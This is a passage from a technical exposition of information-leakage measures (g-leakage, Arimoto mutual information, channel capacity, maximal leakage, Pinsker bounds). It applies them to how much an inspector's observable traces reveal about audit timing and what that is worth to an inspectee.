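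Alvim and colleagues prove that additive leakage stays the same if every payoff changes by a constant, or by an amount that depends only on the secret. The second result is useful for audits, which often disrupt a site even if they find nothing. If each audit costs the inspectee 0.5 in lost work, its best expected gain is −0.1 without the sign and 0.22 with it. The difference is still 0.32, but the ratio is negative, so it has no logarithm.

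Multiplying all payoffs by the same factor does change additive leakage, which is useful here because it lets the inspector state the leak in money. If an undetected violation is worth $10,000, the sign is worth $3,200 per period, and a risk-neutral inspectee would pay a lookout up to that amount to watch for it. Alvim and colleagues likewise argue that an attacker who has to pay for an attack will want to know the difference in expected gain.

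They also show that two leaks can raise an attacker's chance of success by the same ratio but differ greatly in effect. Suppose a program stores random 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users and reveals one of them. For an attacker who wants all the passwords, the chance of success rises from 2^−10,000 to 2^−9,990, which is still negligible. For an attacker who wants any one password, no matter whose, it rises from 2^−10 to 1. Both leaks are 10 bits.

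Differences can also mislead. Alvim and colleagues consider a rise in vulnerability from 0.000001 to 0.300001 far more significant than one from 0.4 to 0.7, and suggest that a leak matters only if it is large both as a ratio and as a difference. That seems reasonable for a secret that someone is trying to keep safe, but less so for an inspectee that counts its gains in money, since an extra 0.3 is worth the same from any starting point. Additive leakage, calculated with the inspectee's own payoffs, is therefore the better choice for audits.

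Mutual information is an additive g-leakage in which the actions are forecasts and the gain is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the true value. This leakage is the drop in log loss for the forecaster described earlier. Mutual information is therefore the right measure for an inspectee with those payoffs, though few inspectees have them.

### What a single trace is worth

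All these figures are averages over traces, but an inspector may want to know how much one sign revealed. The obvious method, comparing the vulnerability after that sign with the prior vulnerability, can give a negative leak even when the inspectee has learned something. In the worked example, a sign lowers the chance of a correct guess from 0.80 to 0.60, which gives a leak of −0.415 bits.

Researchers disagree about such negative values. Ding, Farokhi and colleagues (2025), in *α-leakage Interpretation of Rényi Capacity*, use a family of measures that includes this one to define the leakage for each output of a channel, and accept that this leakage can be negative. Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, consider the negative values misleading. They argue that the usual method uses the adversary's beliefs both to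 choose an action and to judge its success, and that the standard for success therefore changes once a trace appears. They propose judging both the action chosen before the trace and the one chosen after it by the best information now available.

A sign changes the best guess from "no audit", which would then be right 40% of the time, to "audit", which is right 60% of the time, an improvement of 0.2. Without a sign, the guess doesn't change, so there is no improvement. Signs appear in 20% of periods, so the average improvement is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which equals the rise in vulnerability from 0.80 to 0.84.

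The same method gives the opposite pattern for the inspectee's own payoffs, because the inspectee profits only in periods without a sign. The 0.070 bits of min-entropy leakage therefore come entirely from periods in which the inspectee makes no profit.

An average can also obscure a rare but complete leak. In Smith's example, the first office sends an email with the full audit schedule one time in eight. For such cases, Soares and colleagues describe a worst-case version of g-leakage, which uses the most valuable trace instead of the average. Under this version, the first office gives the inspectee certainty about the schedule.

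### From cautious bettors to single guesses

Mutual information and min-entropy leakage belong to one family of measures, each of which corresponds to a bettor with a different attitude to risk. Economists describe these attitudes with the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed sum that a person values as much as a gamble. For example, a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average, values a coin toss that turns $100 into either $50 or $200 at $125. A person with a relative risk aversion of 1, like Kelly's gambler, values it at $100, because a halving cancels a doubling. A person with a risk aversion of 2 values it at $80.

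The family uses a generalization of entropy that Alfréd Rényi introduced. For an order α other than 1, the Rényi entropy of the draw is

H_α(X) = (1/(1 − α)) log₂ Σ P(x)^α.

The information theorist Suguru Arimoto defined a matching conditional entropy:

H_α(X|Y) = (α/(1 − α)) log₂ Σ_y (Σ_x P(x, y)^α)^(1/α).

Arimoto mutual information of order α is the difference H_α(X) − H_α(X|Y). As α approaches 1 it becomes ordinary mutual information, and as α goes to infinity it becomes min-entropy leakage.

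*Characterisation of quantum betting tasks in terms of Arimoto mutual information* (Ducuara and Skrzypczyk, 2021) shows what the orders in between measure. The paper is mainly about quantum systems but includes a result for ordinary horse races in which every horse pays the same odds and the bettor stakes everything. For a bettor with risk aversion 1/α, side information multiplies the certainty equivalent of the race by 2 to the power of the Arimoto mutual information of order α.

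The smuggler with two depots illustrates this if goods at both depots now sell for the same multiple of their cost. The audit probabilities and the original sign are unchanged. The weaker sign appears with probability 0.3 before an audit in the north and 0.1 before one in the south.

| Order α | Risk aversion | Stock in the north with no trace | Leak from the original sign (bits) | Leak from the weaker sign (bits) |
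|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 67% | 0.103 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 0.153 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 94% | 0.150 | 0.031 |
| ∞ | 0 | 100% | 0.070 | 0 |

Order infinity describes a risk-neutral smuggler, who makes a single guess and puts everything in the depot more likely to escape the audit. The original sign raises the chance of escape from 80% to 84%, which raises his expected gain by 5%. The weaker sign never changes which depot is safer, so it does not raise his expected gain.

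Order 1 describes the smuggler of Kelly's theory, who divides the stock anew after every trace, so even the weaker sign is useful. Order 2 describes a bolder smuggler, who keeps only 6% of the stock in the south as insurance. Orders below 1 describe more cautious smugglers. As the order α approaches zero, the smuggler splits the stock evenly between the depots and would move it only if a trace ruled out an audit at one of them.

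Kamatsuka and Yoshida (2026) reach the same interpretation of α through gain functions in *A Generalized Leakage Interpretation of Alpha-Mutual Information*. Their adversary assigns a probability to each possible secret, and its gain depends on the probability it assigned to the true one. When α is lower, assigning a low probability to the true secret reduces the adversary's gain more, so the adversary spreads its probability more evenly across the possible secrets.

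These orders describe attitudes to one kind of bet. Ducuara and Skrzypczyk's result assumes equal odds, although the odds make no difference at order 1. It also assumes that the bettor must stake everything. The inspectee in the worked example is risk-neutral, but order infinity doesn't describe it, because it can decline the bet by complying and because it loses 5 times as much in an audit as it gains without one. Additive g-leakage accounts for both facts. It can also account for risk aversion if the inspector enters the payoffs as the inspectee values them. For example, an inspectee that dreads a penalty of 5 as much as a risk-neutral one would dread a penalty of 10 gets nothing from the original sign.

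Ducuara and Skrzypczyk also extend the family to negative orders, which describe bettors who must pay when they bet on the true outcome and so try to avoid it. As α goes to minus infinity, the bettor is again risk-neutral, and the leak is the logarithm of the factor by which side information cuts the chance of picking the true value. This is closer to the position of the inspectee that had to choose a weekday for its violation. Once it learns of the inspector's appointment, its chance of picking the audit day falls from 20% to zero. The leak is therefore infinite at order minus infinity, although it is only 0.322 bits at order 1 and at order infinity.

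## Channel capacity: limits that hold for any audit rate

Every leak calculated so far depends on the audit rate, and g-leakage also depends on what the inspectee gains and loses. An inspector may be unsure of both. Audit rates change with budgets and staff, and an inspectee that has heard rumors of a crackdown has its own prior. Payoffs vary from site to site, and few inspectees will disclose them. The value of information can also change later. Alvim and colleagues give the example of a person's favorite dish, which may be harmless to reveal until medical researchers link it to a disease.

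The inspector is more likely to know the channel, because its own habits create the traces. It can check how often its car is parked outside the hotel before an audit and how often at other times. Channel capacity is the largest leak a channel allows under any prior, so the inspector can calculate it from those two frequencies alone.

### Shannon capacity

Shannon capacity is the largest mutual information over all priors:

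C = max I(X;Y),

where the maximum is over the probabilities P(x) of the draw. Claude Shannon introduced it in 1948 as the highest rate, in bits per use, at which a sender can transmit messages almost without error over a noisy channel.

In the worked example, the sign leaks 0.153 bits at an audit rate of 0.2 and 0.214 bits at a rate of 0.5. The most it can leak on average at any audit rate is 0.215 bits, reached at a rate of about 0.47.

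With a yes-or-no draw, an inspector can find the peak by trying different audit rates. A draw among hundreds of sites needs a better method, and the usual one is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972. It starts by giving every value of the draw the same probability, then repeats two steps:

1. For each value x, calculate how much the trace reveals on average when x is the true draw: d(x) = Σ P(y|x) log₂ [P(y|x) / P(y)], summed over traces.
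2. Multiply each P(x) by 2 to the power d(x), and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

The process gives more weight to values with distinctive traces. As those values become more common, their traces become less surprising and d(x) falls. The process settles when d(x) is the same for every value still in use, and that shared value is the capacity. At every stage, the capacity lies between the P(x)-weighted average of d(x) and the largest d(x), so the user can stop when the gap between them is small enough.

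For the sign, the first pass gives 0.186 bits for an audit and 0.242 for no audit. The capacity must therefore be between their average, 0.214 bits, and the larger value, 0.242 bits. The audit rate then moves from 0.5 to 0.490, and after ten passes it is about 0.467.

### Min-capacity

Min-capacity is the largest min-entropy leakage over all priors, and finding it takes no search. Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2009), in *Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks*, proved that a trace improves a guesser's chances by the largest factor when all values of the draw are equally likely. That factor is the sum, over all traces, of the largest probability in the trace's column of the channel:

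min-capacity = log₂ Σ_y max_x P(y|x).

In the worked example, a sign is most likely before an audit, with probability 0.6, and no sign is most likely when no audit is coming, with probability 0.9. These probabilities add up to 1.5, so the min-capacity is log₂ 1.5, or 0.585 bits. If the inspector audited half the time, observing whether there was a sign would raise the chance of guessing correctly from 50% to 75%.

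For any yes-or-no draw, the min-capacity is log₂(1 + D), where D is the total variation distance between the distributions of traces with and without an audit. The 1 + D is the sum, over all traces, of the larger of each trace's two probabilities. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the gap between them. Over all traces, the half-sums add up to 1, because each row of the channel adds up to 1, and the half-gaps add up to D. For the sign, D is 0.5, so 1 + D is again 1.5.

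Min-capacity is zero only if each trace is as likely with an audit as without one. Min-entropy leakage, however, can be zero when audits are rare, even if the traces depend on the audit choice. The weaker sign, which appeared with probability 0.3 before an audit, had a min-entropy leakage of zero at an audit rate of 0.2, but its min-capacity is log₂ 1.2, or 0.263 bits.

### The miracle theorem

The definition of min-capacity refers only to correct guesses, but min-capacity also limits what an inspectee with other aims can get from a trace. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, proved a result that they called the miracle theorem. For every prior, and every gain function g that is never negative,

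log₂ [V_g(X|Y) / V_g(X)] ≤ min-capacity.

The proof takes three lines:

V_g(X|Y) = Σ_y max_w Σ_x P(x) P(y|x) g(w, x)

≤ Σ_y [max_x′ P(y|x′)] × max_w Σ_x P(x) g(w, x)

= [Σ_y max_x′ P(y|x′)] × V_g(X).

The first line is the posterior g-vulnerability, in which the inspectee picks the best action w for each trace y. The second line replaces every P(y|x) with the largest probability in that trace's column. Since no gain is negative, this cannot lower the total. The largest probability does not depend on x, so it can move outside the sum over x. The remaining factor is the prior g-vulnerability, which is the same for every trace.

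The theorem doesn't apply directly to the worked example because the inspectee can lose 5, which is a negative payoff. Adding 5 to each of the inspectee's payoffs raises that one to 0. The sign then leaks 0.090 bits, as it did with the ordinary profit of 5 considered earlier, which is below the limit of 0.585 bits.

The theorem holds, but its limit is useless to this inspector because it allows the inspectee's expected gain to rise from 5 to 7.5. Even an inspectee that foresaw every audit would gain only 5.8.

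The inspector gets a much tighter limit by adding the 5 only in periods with an audit. This is allowed because additive leakage stays the same if a payoff changes by an amount that depends only on the draw. With this change, compliance earns 5 in periods with an audit and nothing in others, and a violation earns 1 without an audit and nothing with one. The best expected gain rises from 1 to 1.32, and the theorem limits the increase to 0.5. This limit is above the actual increase of 0.32 but well below the 0.8 that perfect foresight would add.

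If the penalty were 4 instead of 5, the same calculation would give a limit of 0.4, and the sign would be worth exactly that much. The deterrence threshold would then be 1/5, equal to the audit rate. Alvim and colleagues prove that such a worst case exists for every prior that gives each value of the draw a nonzero probability. The gain function that produces it rewards a correct guess in inverse proportion to the probability of the value guessed. An inspector who commits to the threshold audit rate, as the theory of inspector leadership recommends, therefore unintentionally creates the worst case.

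### Why losses need the additive version

With negative payoffs, the leak can exceed the min-capacity by any amount. Suppose the inspector in the worked example audits only 15% of the time, too rarely to deter violations. An inspectee that always violates then earns an average of 0.10 per period. If it complies whenever it sees the sign, it earns 0.465. The ratio is 4.65, which would be a leak of 2.2 bits from a draw that can hold at most one bit.

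The proof fails at its second line, because increasing the probability of a loss lowers the total instead of raising it. The ratio also means little when gains and losses nearly cancel, since it can be huge even when the inspectee gains little.

For an inspectee with losses, the inspector can instead find the largest additive leak over all audit rates. With a penalty of L, this maximum is D × L/(1 + L), and it occurs when the audit rate equals the deterrence threshold. In the worked example, it is 0.417 per period, at an audit rate of 1/6. At lower rates, the inspectee would often violate anyway, so the sign adds less to its gains. At higher rates, fewer periods without a sign are safe enough to exploit.

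Additive capacities can be hard to compute for draws with many values. Braun and colleagues show that the largest additive increase in the chance of a correct guess always occurs at a prior that is uniform over some subset of the values. The number of subsets doubles with each extra value. Alvim and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

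### Maximal leakage

An inspectee may want to know something other than the draw, such as which member of the inspector's staff will come. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) defines maximal leakage for cases where the adversary's target is unknown. The target U can be any function of the draw, possibly randomized, as long as the trace depends on U only through the draw. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor, over all such U, by which the trace can raise the chance of guessing U.

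Suppose that whenever the inspector in the worked example is not auditing the site, it visits one of four others, chosen at random. All five sites are then equally likely, so someone guessing where the inspector is will be right 20% of the time. After a sign, the guess "this site" is right 60% of the time. After no sign, a guess of any one of the other four is right 22.5% of the time. The overall chance of a correct guess rises from 20% to 30%, a factor of 1.5, so the leak is the full 0.585 bits. For someone guessing only whether an audit is coming at this site, the same sign raises the chance of being right from 80% to 84%.

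Issa and colleagues prove that no target can give a larger factor. They construct the worst case by splitting the more likely values of the draw into parts as likely as the rarest value, just as the four other sites split "no audit" into four. The resulting formula is the min-capacity formula, except that it leaves out values of the draw that never occur.

The two measures are therefore equal if the inspector uses every option at least occasionally. Suppose the rules also permit a full inspection, for which the inspector would arrive in an unmistakable van. Min-capacity includes this option and rises to log₂ 2.5, or 1.32 bits. Maximal leakage stays at 0.585 bits if the inspector never carries out a full inspection.

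Issa and colleagues also show that the limit doesn't rise if the adversary chooses its target after seeing the trace, makes several guesses or only has to guess approximately. The limit holds for non-negative gain functions too, which gives another version of the miracle theorem.

Min-capacity also bounds leakage about facts that are only correlated with the secret. In Cynthia Dwork's example, which Alvim and colleagues recall, someone who knows that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman can learn his height from statistics about Lithuanian women. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) calls min-capacity the most robust estimate of leakage, because it is an upper bound for every prior and gain function, and some scenario always reaches that bound.

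### The case against mutual information

Issa and colleagues think a leakage measure should show a designer what an adversary can achieve, require few assumptions about that adversary, and match intuition about familiar leaks. They argue that mutual information fails the first and third requirements. Its established interpretations come from data transmission and compression, which are different problems from keeping a secret.

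Smith's two programs show that a leakage measure can give counterintuitive results. In the version with two audit offices, the first office can email any of 2^101 complete schedules or send nothing, so its maximal leakage is 101 bits, compared with 14 for the second office. The mutual information is 13.17 bits for the first office and 14 for the second.

Maximal leakage is provably never smaller than mutual information and can exceed it by any factor. Suppose an inspector audits half the time, and a sign appears with probability 0.55 before an audit and 0.45 otherwise. The mutual information is 0.007 bits and the maximal leakage is 0.138 bits, about 19 times as much. With probabilities of 0.505 and 0.495, the ratio is about 200.

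Issa and colleagues argue that Shannon capacity is not a safe upper limit on leakage, even though we might expect a sender who wants to communicate to get more through a channel than an inspector who is trying to hide. Shannon capacity counts only messages that the receiver can reconstruct almost without error, while an adversary can benefit from a guess that is often wrong. They prove that restricting maximal leakage to targets that an adversary can recover reliably over many uses of the channel gives exactly the Shannon capacity.

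They recommend Shannon capacity for covert channels, in which the sender and receiver work together. If a corrupt inspector chose audit dates to pass a secret message, and the inspectee could see only the sign, the message could contain about 11 bits per 52 periods.

The argument against mutual information is persuasive for passwords, because a partial password is usually worthless, but it is less persuasive for audits. The first office's 101 bits are a fair measure of the risk from an inspectee that needs the entire schedule, but they are misleading for one that violates a week at a time, because it gains almost the same from either office.

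### How much the limits overstate

A limit that holds for every audit rate can be far higher than the leak at the rate the inspector uses. The table compares the two for the original sign and the payoffs of the worked example.

| Measure | At an audit rate of 0.2 | Largest at any audit rate | Audit rate where it is largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.153 | 0.215 | 0.47 |
| Min-entropy leakage (bits) | 0.070 | 0.585 | 0.50 |
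| Inspectee's extra gain per period | 0.32 | 0.417 | 0.17 |

The gap grows when audits are rare. At an audit rate of 2%, the mutual information is only 0.021 bits, about a tenth of the Shannon capacity. Smith's first office is a more extreme case. Its Shannon capacity is also 101 bits, because the two capacities are equal when the draw completely determines the trace, as Alvim and colleagues note. But the leak gets that high only if nearly all schedules end in three weeks without an audit, and with fair coin tosses one in eight does.

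Two traces with the same min-capacity can also differ greatly in value. Braun and colleagues compare two channels, each with three inputs and three outputs. In audit terms, an inspector visits one of three sites at random, and each channel is an informant who names one of the sites. Both informants name the right site two times in three. When the first is wrong, it is equally likely to name either of the other sites. The second informant's mistakes follow a fixed pattern, so each report rules out one site.

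Both informants double the chance of guessing the audited site, from 1/3 to 2/3, so both have a min-capacity of one bit. Their Shannon capacities differ, at 1/3 and 2/3 of a bit. Braun and colleagues treat this difference as a flaw in Shannon capacity, because the two informants are equally useful to someone who makes a single guess. But the difference matters to an inspectee that controls all three sites, can commit one violation at a site of its choice and faces a penalty of 5. The first informant's report leaves every site with an audit probability of at least 1/6, so the inspectee can only break even. The second informant's report rules out an audit at one site, so the inspectee violates there and gains 1 every time.

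Even maximal leakage may be too lenient, because it averages over traces and a rare but complete disclosure hardly affects it. If a clerk reveals the draw in 1% of periods and stays silent in the rest, the maximal leakage is log₂ 1.01, or 0.014 bits. Issa and colleagues accept this because their designer tolerates sufficiently unlikely disclosures.

Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, consider such averages inadequate for sensitive data such as health records. They measure each trace separately, by the largest factor by which it raises the probability of any value of the draw. In the worked example, a sign triples the probability of an audit, a leak of 1.585 bits, and the absence of a sign raises the probability of no audit by a factor of 1.125, a leak of 0.170 bits. The average of the two factors, weighted by how often each trace occurs, is 1.5, and its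 logarithm is the maximal leakage. If the clerk reveals an audit, its probability rises from 0.2 to 1, a leak of 2.32 bits. The leak from each trace depends on the audit rate, so the inspector can no longer calculate it from the channel alone.

An inspector who announces an audit rate and keeps to it knows the prior, provided the inspectee believes the announcement. The inspector can then calculate the leak at that rate and doesn't need a limit that covers every rate. Capacities are more useful when the rate is undecided or varies between sites. They apply across rates only if the channel stays the same when the rate changes, which may not be true. For example, an inspector who doubles the number of audits might start renting a room at the hotel by the month. The car would then often be there when no audit was coming, and the inspector would have to measure the channel again.

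## What leaked bits are worth in a single audit

An inspector who knows its audit rate and how many bits leak can bound what the inspectee gains from them in one period. The leak limits how much the traces can differ with and without an audit, and that difference limits the inspectee's extra gain. Here ε is the audit rate, P₁(y) is the probability of trace y when an audit is coming, and P₀(y) is its probability when none is.

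### Total variation distance

The total variation distance D is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₁ and P₀ give to the same event. An event here is any set A of traces, so

D = max |P₁(A) − P₀(A)| = ½ Σ |P₁(y) − P₀(y)|.

The event with the largest difference in probability contains every trace that is more likely without an audit. In the worked example, that event is "no sign", which has probability 0.4 with an audit and 0.9 without one, so D is 0.5. D is 0 when the traces are independent of the draw and 1 when every trace reveals the draw.

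Cryptographers use the same distance to judge encryption. In *A Cryptographic Treatment of the Wiretap Channel*, Bellare, Tessaro and Vardy (2012) consider an adversary who must guess which of two equally likely messages a ciphertext hides. The best adversary is right with probability (1 + D)/2, where D is the distance between the ciphertext distributions that the two messages produce. Bellare, Tessaro and Vardy also prove that a small enough leak, measured in bits of mutual information, guarantees a small D.

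### Pinsker's inequality

That link is an inequality about relative entropy. For two distributions P and Q, the relative entropy is KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln[P(y)/Q(y)]. The natural logarithm gives the result in nats, and one bit is 0.693 nats. Pinsker's inequality states that

KL(P‖Q) ≥ 2 × (total variation distance between P and Q)².

Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, gives a short proof. Suppose first that there are only two traces, with probabilities p and 1 − p under P, and q and 1 − q under Q. The distance is then |p − q|, and

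KL(P‖Q) = ∫ (p − x) / (x(1 − x)) dx ≥ 4 ∫ (p − x) dx = 2(p − q)²,

where both integrals run from q to p. The inequality holds because x(1 − x) is never more than 1/4. If there are more than two traces, sort them into those that are more likely under P and the rest. This grouping leaves the distance unchanged and, by the data-processing inequality, can't increase the relative entropy, so the two-trace result applies.

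To use this for audits, let P = εP₁ + (1 − ε)P₀ be the overall distribution of traces. Mutual information is the average relative entropy between the traces in each kind of period and the traces overall:

I = ε KL(P₁‖P) + (1 − ε) KL(P₀‖P).

The overall distribution lies between the other two, at a distance of (1 − ε)D from P₁ and εD from P₀. Applying Pinsker's inequality to each term gives

I ≥ 2ε(1 − ε)²D² + 2(1 − ε)ε²D² = 2ε(1 − ε)D²,

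and therefore

D ≤ √(I / (2ε(1 − ε))), with I in nats.

In the worked example, the sign leaks 0.153 bits, or 0.106 nats. With ε = 0.2, D can be at most 0.575, and its true value is 0.5.

If the chance of an audit is 50%, the limit becomes √(2I). Bellare and colleagues use a bound of this form for encryption. *Cryptographic and Information-theoretic Security Capacities for General Arbitrarily Varying Wiretap Channels* (2026) extends it to channels that can take many forms by using the worst one. An inspector whose habits change from month to month could likewise use the worst of those habits. Both works apply Pinsker's inequality once, to secrets and traces together. For audits, it is better to treat periods with and without an audit separately, because applying the inequality once would give a looser limit in the worked example, 0.72 instead of 0.575.

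The limit is useful only for small leaks. At an audit rate of 0.2, it reaches 1 and rules nothing out once 0.46 of the draw's 0.72 bits have leaked. For large relative entropies, Canonne recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber bound, which limits the distance to √(1 − e^(−KL)) and never reaches 1. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's inequality is tighter up to 1.594 nats, where both limit the distance to 0.893. Since the distance between P₁ and P can't exceed 1 − ε, the Bretagnolle–Huber bound helps an inspector only if audits are rarer than about one period in nine. At an audit rate of 1%, it raises the leak at which the limit becomes useless from 0.029 to 0.057 bits. An inspector who knows the channel can calculate D directly instead.

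### From distance to gain

A trace is useful to a would-be violator when it lowers the probability of an audit. The average fall over all periods, counting any rise as zero, is exactly ε(1 − ε)D. In the worked example, "no sign" lowers the probability by 0.1 in 80% of periods, so the average fall is 0.08, which matches the formula's 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5.

A violation has an expected payoff of 1 − q(1 + L) when the audit probability is q, so each unit by which q falls is worth 1 + L. This suggests that the trace adds at most (1 + L)ε(1 − ε)D to the inspectee's gain. To prove it, suppose that the inspectee violates after the traces in some set A and complies after the others. Its expected gain is

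P(A) × [1 − ε(1 + L)] + (1 + L) ε(1 − ε) × [P₀(A) − P₁(A)].

The first term is what the inspectee would earn by violating equally often without looking at the traces. The second is what it earns by using the traces to time its violations, which is at most (1 + L)ε(1 − ε)D. If blind violations lose money, the first term is negative or zero, so the total gain is within this limit. If blind violations are profitable, the inspectee would violate in every period even without the traces. Complying after some traces gives up part of that profit, so the extra gain from using the traces is again at most the second term.

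In the worked example, the limit is 6 × 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.48. The inspectee actually gains 0.32, which is less than the limit by the 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 it would lose by violating blindly in 80% of periods. The limit is exact only when the audit rate equals the deterrence threshold, where a blind violation earns nothing. When the audit rate is far above the threshold, the limit can be much larger than the actual gain. For the earlier inspectee with a penalty of 99 and an audit rate of 2%, the limit is 0.98 per period and the actual gain is 0.09.

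Putting the two steps together gives a limit that needs only the bits, the audit rate and the penalty:

extra gain ≤ (1 + L) √(ε(1 − ε) I / 2), with I in nats.

This is 0.55 for the original sign. The table shows each step of the calculation for signs of different strength, all of which appear with probability 0.1 when no audit is coming.

| Chance of a sign before an audit | Leak (bits) | Limit on D from the bits | True D | Limit on gain from the bits | Limit on gain from true D | Actual gain |
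|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.153 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 0.40 | 0.065 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| 0.30 | 0.033 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.020 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0 |

Most of the slack comes from the second step, and an inspector who knows the channel and the penalty can remove it. As long as blind violations bring no expected gain, the inspectee's exact gain is the sum of (1 − ε)P₀(y) − εL P₁(y) over all traces y where that difference is positive. Apart from a constant factor, this is a hockey-stick divergence, which is similar to total variation distance but gives one of the two distributions extra weight. Esposito, Vandenbroucque and Gastpar (2023), in *Lower Bounds on the Bayesian Risk via Information Measures*, studied the related problem of how small an estimator's expected loss can be, given the information it receives.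 They tried many measures of information, and a variant of the hockey-stick divergence gave the strongest lower bounds in all their examples.

### Why a hundredth of a bit matters

The limit on D contains a square root, so making a leak 100 times smaller may reduce the inspectee's advantage only tenfold. Suppose an inspector tosses a fair coin to choose one of two sites, and the inspectee violates at one of them. The inspector catches the violation half the time if the inspectee sees no trace of the choice. If there is a trace, the inspectee picks the site that looks safer, and the chance of detection can fall to (1 − D)/2, where D is now the distance between the traces of the two possible visits. A leak of 0.01 bits allows a D of up to 0.118, which cuts detection from 50% to about 44%.

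A simple trace that points to the right site just 56% of the time can do this. *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures and a New Inequality Relating f-Divergences* (Sason, 2015) gives a formula for the smallest leak that can produce a given D when the two cases are equally likely, and a trace of this kind achieves that minimum. The table uses the formula to calculate the lowest possible detection rate. The last column shows a different leak of the same size, from a clerk who occasionally reveals the site and otherwise stays silent.

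| Leak (bits) | Lowest possible detection rate | Detection rate with the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 49.4% | 49.995% |
| 0.001 | 48.1% | 49.95% |
| 0.01 | 44.1% | 49.5% |
| 0.1 | 31.6% | 45% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

A faint hint in every round therefore helps the inspectee far more per bit than a rare disclosure. The hint shifts the inspectee's belief only slightly from 50%, and entropy hardly changes near its peak. A shift of 6 percentage points leaks about 0.01 bits, and a shift of 0.6 points leaks only 0.0001, but the chance of escaping detection changes by the full 6 or 0.6 points.

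*Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of decision maker by how much they gain from a little information. A confident one has a clear best action that small changes in belief don't affect, so the information is worth nothing. A flexible one adjusts its action smoothly, and the value of the information grows with the square of the shift in belief. An undecided one finds two actions equally good, and the value grows in proportion to the shift itself. The forecaster whose gain equals mutual information is flexible, and the inspectee choosing between two sites is undecided, so the inspectee's gain grows like the square root of the forecaster's.

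An inspector who announces the threshold audit rate deliberately leaves the inspectee indifferent between complying and violating. With a penalty of 5, that rate is 1/6. Suppose a sign appears with probability 0.63 before an audit and 0.47 otherwise. It leaks only 0.010 bits, about 1.6% of the uncertainty about whether an audit will happen, but it is worth 0.13 per period to the inspectee, or 16% of the value of perfect foresight. At an audit rate of 0.2, the same inspectee prefers to comply, and a weak enough sign is worthless because it doesn't change that choice.

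De Lara and Gossner also compare two ways of learning over a short time. In the first, an undecided observer watches a signal that drifts up or down amid constant noise. The value of watching grows with the square root of the time, so the first moments are worth the most. In the second, the observer waits for a rare event that is more frequent in one case than in the other. The value then grows only in proportion to the time, as it does with the clerk's disclosures.

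The square root thus reflects more than a weakness in Pinsker's inequality. Scarlett and Cevher give a matching bound in the other direction. If every trace has probability at least η under Q, then KL(P‖Q) is at most 2/η times D². So when no trace is rare, an inspector who measures the leak in bits will get a reassuringly small number, at most on the order of D².

### What keeps deterrence whole

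An inspector may want to prevent evasion altogether. For that, no trace may push the audit probability below the deterrence threshold. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of an audit, ε/(1 − ε), by the likelihood ratio P₁(y)/P₀(y), and the inspectee complies as long as the resulting odds are at least 1/L. Every trace must therefore satisfy

P₁(y)/P₀(y) ≥ (1 − ε)/(εL).

With an audit rate of 0.2 and a penalty of 5, the right-hand side is 0.8. The original sign fails because the likelihood ratio of "no sign" is 0.4/0.9, or 0.44. The sign that appears before an audit with probability 0.3 narrowly fails, with a ratio of 0.78.

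No positive limit on the average number of bits leaked guarantees this condition. Suppose the inspectee's informant reports "no audit" in one of every thousand unaudited periods, never makes a mistake, and otherwise says nothing. This leaks only 0.00026 bits per period, but the report has a likelihood ratio of zero, so the inspectee can violate safely whenever it comes. However small the leakage budget, an informant who reports rarely enough can stay within it and cause the same problem. The budget does limit the damage, since these violations bring in only 0.0008 per period.

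A larger leak can be harmless. Suppose the inspector arrives in an unmistakable van before one audit in five and leaves no other trace. When the van doesn't appear, the likelihood ratio is 0.8, which leaves the audit probability at 1/6. That is just enough to deter violations, so the inspectee complies in every period. The van leaks 0.098 bits, three times as much as the weaker sign that led to violations in 86% of periods. At this audit rate and penalty, 0.098 bits is the largest leak compatible with full deterrence, because any trace that leaks more must sometimes lower the audit probability below 1/6. For smaller leaks, the number of bits isn't enough to determine whether deterrence holds.

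Privacy researchers have measures for single traces, but most of them limit how far a trace can raise a probability, and deterrence depends on how far it can lower one. *On the Lift, Related Privacy Measures, and Applications to Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs* (Zarrabian, Ding and Sadeghi, 2023) studies the lift, which is the posterior divided by the prior, and finds that several common measures restrict only the largest lift. In 1,000 randomly generated examples, the smallest lifts covered a much wider range than the largest. Because extreme falls in probability were rare, the paper suggests limiting falls less strictly than rises, which makes data more useful for a given level of privacy. An inspector should instead restrict falls and can leave rises unlimited, because a trace that makes an audit look more likely does not weaken deterrence.

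*Information Density Bounds for Privacy* (Saeidian, Grosse and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure of such falls called pointwise maximal cost. It is the logarithm of the largest factor by which a trace lowers the probability of any value of the secret. The paper derives it by considering an adversary who wants to avoid damaging mistakes. In the worked example, the audit probability may fall from 0.2 to 1/6, a factor of 1.2, so a limit of log₂ 1.2, or 0.263 bits, on every trace would preserve deterrence. The absence of a sign halves the audit probability, so it has a pointwise maximal cost of 1 bit. The limit is stricter than necessary because it also covers falls in the probability of no audit, so it would rule out the van, which lowers that probability to zero.

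If the inspector can't change the traces, it can audit more often. Let r be the smallest likelihood ratio of any trace. Solving the condition for the audit rate gives

ε ≥ 1/(1 + Lr).

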